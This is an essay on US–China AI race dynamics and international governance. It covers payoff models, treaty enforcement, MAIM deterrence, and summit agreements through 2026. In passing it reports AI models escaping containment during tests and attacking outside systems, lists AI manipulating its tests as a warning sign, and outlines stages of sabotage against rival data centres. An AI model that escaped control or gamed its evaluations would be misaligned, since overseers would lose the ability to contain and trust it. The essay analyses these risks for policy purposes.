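*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk and one country may be ahead. In its "informed enemies" case, the winner takes everything. The formulas imply that two equally advanced countries could then sustain a mutual pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. Between those levels, the outcome depends on trust.

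In their model, a country that is well ahead has little reason to race because it would probably win anyway. The country behind is more tempted to cut corners, which suggests that China would need more persuading than the United States. But a country that pauses in the model can still win later. The leader would give up much more under a treaty that might prohibit superintelligence for decades.

### How likely is disaster?

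Much of the argument between supporters and opponents of a treaty is about how likely a disaster is, how much the winner would gain and whether the other country would cheat. In this game, if the chance of disaster were 10 to 20 per cent, as Hinton estimates, a country would do better to hold back as long as its rival's chance of cheating was below 31 to 69 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, the median in the largest survey of researchers, racing would always be the better choice.

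Those estimates are about AI in general, though, not one country's decision to race. How bad a disaster would be also matters as much as how likely it is. Someone who scores extinction at −100 instead of −10 would want to hold back when the rival is holding back, at any risk above 1 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys make 15 per cent a reasonable figure to try, but it does not come directly from them. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries set up. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

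Trump's public statements do not suggest that he expects AI to cause a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a September report in which he said that reining in AI requires only a smart president. Two months later he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). Xi may well be sincere, but his statement is weak evidence of that, because a country that is behind in AI benefits if the country ahead slows down.

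A government that believes the risk is real might still take it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They worry that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percent chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

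### How much would the winner gain?

For some governments, losing the race might be as bad as the disaster itself, and Katzke and Futerman's example treats the two as equally bad for the United States. If the country that holds back alone gets −10 in every case, a 15 per cent risk of disaster justifies restraint only if the chance of cheating is below about 11 per cent, instead of 56 per cent. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 4, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice until the risk reached 35 per cent.

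American officials often talk as if the prize were that large. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at all intellectual work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the AI race would bring that much power. A country might be able to dominate a rival that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind its own. Wars also take large numbers of weapons, which even a brilliant AI could not build quickly while robots remain limited. A country that is behind can learn from the leader's published models or steal the leader's model weights. They report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a major government.

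The strongest reply is that AI could speed up its own development. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the Americans. That is a short time in ordinary competition, but it could amount to several years' progress if AI did the research. However, a country could lose control of its AI during such a rapid advance, and then it would have won nothing. This makes a safe and decisive victory less likely than the slogans suggest, though a frightened government might not want to rely on that.

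China seems less committed to a race to superintelligence than Washington assumes. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear bent on racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for the idea in Chinese leaders' public statements, the country's investments or how it concentrates resources. But the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, which American officials would find hard to ignore even though it is not a government plan.

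### Would the other country cheat?

The American and Chinese governments both have reasons to expect cheating. American officials can point to advanced chips smuggled into China, although China never agreed to the export rules the smugglers break. Chinese officials can point to treaties the United States has left, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, twice, the Paris Agreement. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips.

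Recent diplomacy has probably done little to change this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the November meeting. The two leaders agreed there that people should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). By several accounts, their channel for reporting AI incidents is just an open line between the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*).

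Distrust can also cause the race each country fears. Above the 7 per cent threshold, a country that speeds up as a precaution gives its rival a good reason to speed up too, so they can both end up racing even if neither is aggressive.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement can work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and has serious enough consequences. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would make both slow down or pause AI development, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Examples of these signs include AI doing much more AI research on its own, manipulating its tests, or moving quickly towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities.

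Like Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty, this would be easier to sign than a halt. But negotiators would have to settle the exact levels soon. AI's share of the research at Anthropic has grown so quickly this year that a rule against rapid growth in automated research would arguably apply already, so the Americans might refuse to sign it.

Starting with small commitments would also help. MIRI suggests that the two countries first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then exchange information and test inspection methods before they accept limits on training. At each step, a country that cheated would gain relatively little, and each country would learn something about whether its rival keeps its word. But a few years of these early steps might use up the time available.

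### Rewards and penalties

Governments can also change the payoffs. Suppose the risk of disaster is 8 per cent. If other countries impose a penalty of 0.5 on a lone racer, holding back makes sense when the chance of cheating is below about 40 per cent, compared with 12 per cent without the penalty. Raising the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 3.5 has the same effect. A fairly modest reward or penalty could therefore make up for a good deal of distrust, provided that racing is already barely worth the risk.

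*The Manhattan Trap* expresses doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so sanctions are most useful against an undecided government.

The most obvious way to reward members and punish violators is to grant or withdraw access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues would ban sales of these chips and the equipment to make them to countries outside their agreement, and offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses. For most countries this would be a strong reason to join. China, however, is already under American export controls, so threatening to cut it off from the best chips would now put much less pressure on it. Offering to lift the controls would be a stronger incentive. But China could then use the chips to race if it later broke the agreement, so they would have to go into inspected data centres.

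Shared benefits would matter more to countries that have no hope of building frontier AI themselves. They could receive medical tools, computing time or finished models known to be safe. The United States and China can make most of these on their own, so a treaty would mainly give them safety from each other.

A treaty could also fund jobs for AI researchers who might otherwise lose theirs and go to work for a country outside it. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. AI researchers would cost far more to employ, but a few thousand salaries would still be a small expense for governments serious about stopping their work.

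Trade sanctions are the usual penalty for breaking the rules, but few countries could afford a long trade war with the United States or China. At the November summit the two governments discussed about $60 billion in tariff reductions and agreed to extend their trade truce. Each has a lot to lose from a new dispute, which would discourage cheating but also make the other side reluctant to punish it, especially if the evidence was unclear.

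Wagman's former field offers another kind of penalty. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering. The task force has no police and no treaty of its own, but banks become much more cautious about doing business with the countries it lists. Chip makers and cloud companies might treat countries on an AI list the same way, for fear of legal trouble at home. An AI list would work best on small and mid-sized countries, as the money-laundering lists do.

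### Force as a last resort

Article XII of the MIRI draft goes much further, letting a member act against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member would first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or destroy a data centre.

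Under the draft, such operations must be necessary and proportionate, and must end when the threat does. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the operation to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each operation.

These limits would give less protection than they seem to. The United States or China could veto a Council finding that its own attack was unjustified. A country that never joined is a likely target, but it would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and many governments would call bombing a data centre an act of aggression.

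One objection is that enforcement could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that governments frightened enough of superintelligence would use force anyway, with or without a treaty. They argue that putting the threat in a treaty makes it clearer, and so less likely to be needed, and lets the drafters limit the use of force. MIRI adds that the rest of the agreement gives governments peaceful ways to settle disputes first. This partly answers the objection, because a government that could ask for an inspection would have more time to find out what a suspicious data centre was doing than one that had to guess.

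In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that force might be necessary and that saving the human race would justify even a war. But they expect little need for force, because they think a leader who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would not want to build it. In their view, people who expect cheating are imagining a technology with a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

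In the game above, a 5 per cent risk is low enough that states do better by racing. If leaders put the risk near 100 per cent, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, almost any treaty would hold. But a country would face enforcement precisely because its leaders did not believe the risk was that high. They would see foreign aircraft destroying a valuable and, as far as they knew, harmless project.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. But North Korea built them despite decades of pressure, and with superintelligence the danger would come from building it at all.

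The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for limited force are also less reassuring than they look, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons. They cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Even against Iran, the 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

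A small country without powerful allies would probably believe a threat of force from a coalition that included both China and the United States, so the coalition would seldom have to carry it out. Threats of force between China and the United States are far more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

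### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think mutual threats could prevent a race without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As with nuclear deterrence, fear of the rival's response holds each country back, because either would sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence.

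The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. Spies find out what the rival's laboratories are doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, perhaps by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

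Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it would be hard to protect an AI project from sabotage. No country can now defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and burying it could make construction take three to five times as long. They think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the world, since governments would never let a rival gain overwhelming power or risk losing control of a superintelligence. In the game, the threat of sabotage removes the payoff of 4 that tempts a country to race alone.

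They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the very abilities it would forbid. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. That may be too strong. The Montreal Protocol has lasted nearly four decades with trade penalties and no threat of force, although its members gave up something much less valuable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in deterrence but think it would only work for a while. Bombing a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model with fewer chips, and as methods improve there will be fewer large targets. Developers would also get better at keeping hackers out, perhaps with the help of AI. Missiles might then be a rival's only option, and it might fire them at the wrong building after misjudging what was inside.

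Deterrence also requires both governments to believe the threat is real. In 1962, Soviet and American leaders knew what a nuclear explosion would do. Today many officials think superintelligence is science fiction, so they may neither fear a rival's project nor expect an attack on their own. Rendall and colleagues note that this complacency makes a preventive war less likely but also makes governments more likely to miss the danger of losing control.

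The record since March 2025 does not support the claim that MAIM is already in force. Anthropic has handed a growing share of its research to AI, the kind of development that should provoke sabotage under the theory. The company published the figures itself, so it apparently did not fear an attack. Perhaps foreign governments would act only at some later point, but a deterrent is not much use if nobody knows where that point is.

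Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these thresholds clear. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, promising not to fortify them, and allowing inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from attempts to build superintelligence. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules. To do all this, the two countries would need to agree on what to forbid and how to check it, and those terms make up most of a treaty.

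The MIRI agreement and MAIM both rely on inspections and leave sabotage as a last resort. The main difference is that members of the MIRI agreement would settle the limits first and try sanctions before force, whereas under MAIM each government decides alone what it will tolerate. A treaty seems safer for that reason, but deterrence could still be useful if talks failed, or as leverage during them.

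### Other countries, open models and companies

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. That delay would be worthwhile, but much shorter than the halt they want.

Each additional country that could race makes it harder to trust that all the others will hold back. With a 15 per cent risk of disaster and one rival, a government needs to be only about 44 per cent sure that the rival will hold back. If there were five rivals and any one of them could win the race, it would need to be about 85 per cent sure that each would hold back. This is a good argument for controlling chip exports before more countries can reach the frontier.

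Some countries other than the United States and China have a lot of influence over chip production, such as the Netherlands, which makes chip-printing machines, and South Korea, which makes fast memory. Scher and colleagues would let such countries join their Executive Council later, but including them from the start would be sensible because the agreement depends on their factories.

Taiwan is the hardest case because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China, which claims the island, would not accept it as a fellow member of a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear plants in Taiwan, which does not belong to the UN, are a partial precedent. But a military crisis over Taiwan would probably end any AI agreement, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race makes such a crisis more dangerous.

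Models with published weights have spread well beyond the control of either government. Yang reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. In poorer countries, their share is about two-thirds. He argues that the Cold War approach of a hotline between two capitals fits only part of the problem, because nuclear weapons, unlike these models, belong to a few states and stay in known places.

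Publishing model weights helps laggards keep up, which makes a decisive victory in the race less likely and gives governments less reason to panic, but it also increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. A treaty that banned the publication of dangerous models would hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies have won so many users by publishing theirs. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as better access to chips.

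Private companies also make agreement harder, because a government may want restraint while its companies want to race. Some companies already use the fear of China to argue against rules at home. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that restrictions on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. Roussel and colleagues point out that elections matter too. A president who faces voters within four years may care more about share prices and jobs than about a danger that might arrive later.

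A company could also try to avoid the rules by spreading its work over several countries, such as by having its headquarters in one, hiring a researcher in another and renting chips in a third. Scher and colleagues' draft makes each country responsible for stopping the work within its borders and requires it to punish violations severely enough to deter people. This would be easier to enforce because companies depend on chips and investors, and a government can act against both. It would be much harder to enforce if the company was working secretly for the government that was supposed to punish it.

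## What have governments agreed to so far?

Governments have made many joint promises about AI since 2023, nearly all of them in non-binding declarations. They have also written one binding treaty, which is not yet in force.

| Agreement | Who joined | Does it bind? | What it asks of governments | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No | Study the risks together | No |
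| Seoul statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | Work out which risks are too severe | No |
| Council of Europe convention (September 2024) | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Yes, once in force | Make AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members report to one another |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | No | Keep AI open, inclusive and ethical | No |
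| UN panel and dialogue (August 2025) | All UN members | No | Nothing, though they can attend | Nothing to check |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No | Cooperate voluntarily | No |
| Declaration on human control (September 2026) | 22 countries | No | Keep AI under human control | No |
| US–China understandings (September 2026) | The United States and China | No | Hold talks and open a channel for AI incidents | No |
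| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | No | Support outside testing and share alerts | No |

### The AI summits

At the Bletchley Park summit, the United States and China both signed a warning that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, governments promised to work out at what point a model's risks become too severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for their next meeting. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, went further. They promised to set such limits for themselves and not to develop or release a model they could not keep within them, but the promise did not provide for inspectors.

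The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any agreed limits on AI. France had widened the agenda to include investment, jobs and access to the technology. Britain and the United States did not sign the closing statement. Britain objected partly because it thought the text was too weak on national security. US Vice-President JD Vance told the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry.

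The New Delhi declaration a year later got both American and Chinese support, but its initiatives are all voluntary. Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejects global governance of AI. The number of signatures has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the promises have become weaker. This is what one would expect from Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties, since countries readily join an agreement that requires nothing of them.

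### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. It calls its Framework Convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Countries that join the convention would have to assess and reduce the risks of AI, give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and consider whether to ban particular uses. They would report to a conference of member countries, which could discuss the reports but not inspect or punish anyone.

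The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so lawyers would first have to argue about whether the convention covered them.

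Each member also decides how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will rely on its own AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A country could probably regulate its AI industry lightly without breaking the treaty.

According to Wikipedia's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of Europe's convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and enters into force a little over three months later. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's list of parties showed one ratification, made in May by the EU, which is not a Council member. Even if four more countries had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. It should enter into force eventually, because fifteen of the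 other signatories are Council members, including Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine.

The United States signed the binding AI treaty on the first day, in 2024 under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China has not signed. The treaty leaves out armies, intelligence agencies and most laboratory research, all of which worry Bengio and Hinton.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's 40 experts come from 37 countries and do not represent their governments. The panel concluded in its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities.

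The panel makes no policy recommendations, because its chairs want to avoid politicising its work. The report also leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons. Despite this caution, the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 voted in favour.

Governments discussed the report at the first dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every UN member can take part, but the dialogue is for discussion, not negotiation, so it cannot produce rules. The next one is in New York in May 2027.

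### Speeches at the UN in September

The summer's containment incidents had changed the mood by the time leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly in September. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) summarizes the week. On 21 September, the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that people must keep control of AI.

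The next day Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke to the Security Council on 23 September, the same day as Bengio. They wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

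Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but asked for laws. Among other things, he asked countries to close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Any country with enough customers could do this without a treaty. It would work rather like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, since a company that ignored the rules would lose sales.

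### What Trump and Xi said and what they wrote down

China and the United States agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with a session in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before he arrived, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, called the Chinese foreign ministry's statement light on details and reported no major breakthroughs.

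The American text is almost the same, except that it uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference could cause trouble in a treaty, because the ban on superintelligence that campaigners want would cover every chatbot if the word were used as the administration uses it.

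Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. What they agreed there depends on who describes it.

| Point | Who reported it | In a joint or matching text? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments, in September | Yes |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in September | Yes |
| Exchanging methods of testing models before release | Bessent, in a speech on 10 November | No |
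| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press reports of Trump's remarks on 19 November | No |
| Keeping AI under human control | China, in September and November | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in a television interview on 20 November | No |

The last point would be the most important if it held. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing it in two ways: first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Under the first version, a person would have to approve each target an AI-guided drone chose. Under the second, the drone could choose targets without approval once a general had ordered the attack.

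Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither version. In its one sentence on AI, Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. It attributes no statement about AI to Trump. The Chinese government may have agreed in private and left this out of the report, but either side could very easily drop a promise that only one government has described, and only on television.

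The two countries reached a better agreement than this in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the wording. Lonergan (2026) cites that agreement in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* She argues that the steps of September 2026 are not arms control, because they restrain nobody and have no verification or enforcement. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings.

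By that standard, the incident channel is worth having. If an American model got out during a test and broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government might mistake it for a US government attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to notice what had happened, which took OpenAI several days in July, and then tell the US government.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, so a written text may still follow.

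### Canada's board, the Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board". According to Nichols, it would regulate how developers test, evaluate and release models, and include ways of reporting incidents. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 banking crisis and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That board agrees on standards that its members are expected to write into their own rules, but it has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anybody. If Solomon has the same design in mind, his board could start quickly, but it would not regulate developers itself.

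On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised more about international alerts than the US government has promised to any country except China.

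Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will be in office for nearly all of that year and will have to decide how hard to push. The only UN meeting already planned on the subject is the dialogue in May, which cannot adopt anything binding.

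### The American position

The Trump administration has opposed international authority over AI since it took office. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump repeated the point at the UN in 2026 and again in Shenzhen, where, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

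The Trump administration has changed its mind about talking to China about AI. It proposed the incident channel, and Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By November he was saying that he and Xi had agreed on guardrails.

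This is a real shift, but only towards bilateral deals that either government can abandon. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington also tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An administration that believes this could accept warnings and exchanges of testing methods, but it would find a limit on training much harder to accept.

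### The Chinese position

China has supported international rules more consistently, at least in speeches. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, and it prefers to negotiate through the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. The plan emphasises helping poorer countries use AI and closing the gap with rich ones. Such a body could gain China the support of many countries even if it didn't inspect any laboratories.

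Chinese warnings about AI have become stronger. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership wants them to think about, though an essay there does not commit the government.

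Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to the Party's rule as well as to international security, so its idea of keeping AI under control includes restricting the information Chinese citizens get from it. China's latest five-year plan also calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Like the Americans, Chinese leaders want both safety and the lead, and they have published nothing about which they would give up. They have not offered to open Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors.

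### Smaller states

Most countries have had little part in any of this. In 2024, a UN advisory group examined seven prominent AI agreements made outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. The Geneva dialogue was partly a response to the complaint that most countries were left out.

A place at the UN lets these countries state their views but gives them little influence over the companies. The 22 governments behind September's declaration could have more influence as customers. If they all refused to license models from developers that did not report incidents, companies would have to consider the lost sales. The governments have not proposed this as a group, and some may not want to risk losing AI investment.

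### Measured against the demands

Very few of the measures that Bengio and the open letters called for are legally binding, and the binding ones apply mainly in the EU.

| Demand | Result so far | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|
| Common minimum standards in national law (Bengio, 2023) | Binding in the EU only | The AI Act |
| Talks between the United States and China (Bengio, 2023) | Met in words | The AI dialogue |
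| International reporting of incidents (Bengio and the containment letter, 2026) | Met in words | The US–China channel and the Paris Call |
| Red lines by the end of 2026 (Global Call, 2025) | One principle, in words | The 22-country declaration |
| A cap on training compute (treaty letter, 2023) | Not met | None |
| A UN agency like the nuclear one (Bengio, 2023) | Not met | The UN panel, which only gives advice |
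| Proof of safety and a licence before training (Bengio, 2026) | Not met | None |
| A prohibition on superintelligence (statement, 2025) | Not met | None |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to assess the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. This binds American companies that want European customers, so the Act does more than any of the declarations. Developers can still train any model they like, provided they manage the risks.

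Governments have stated their agreement only to demands that do not slow anyone's research, such as talking to a rival or sending an alert. They have not met any demand that would stop a company from training a model. No government has proposed a cap on compute at a summit in the three years since signatories called for one in 2023.

### What American ratification would take

A president would have to want a treaty before the Senate could vote on one. Trump does not, and his term lasts until January 2029. A later president would need as many as 67 votes in the Senate. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need many votes from the other party.

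The most useful recent example is New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. President Obama had promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons and the laboratories that maintain them, largely to win Republican support. A president seeking approval for an AI treaty might have to offer something similar, such as money for American chip factories or for military AI that the treaty allowed.

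Senators would insist that the treaty bind China too, as they did with Kyoto. They would also ask how anyone could catch China cheating, and supporters would need a better answer than they have now. Supporters have one advantage, which is that people from both parties signed the call to ban superintelligence.

Congress would then have to pass a law to bind the companies. Passing it would take a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. Even an executive agreement would need that law, and China would know that the next president could easily drop the agreement.
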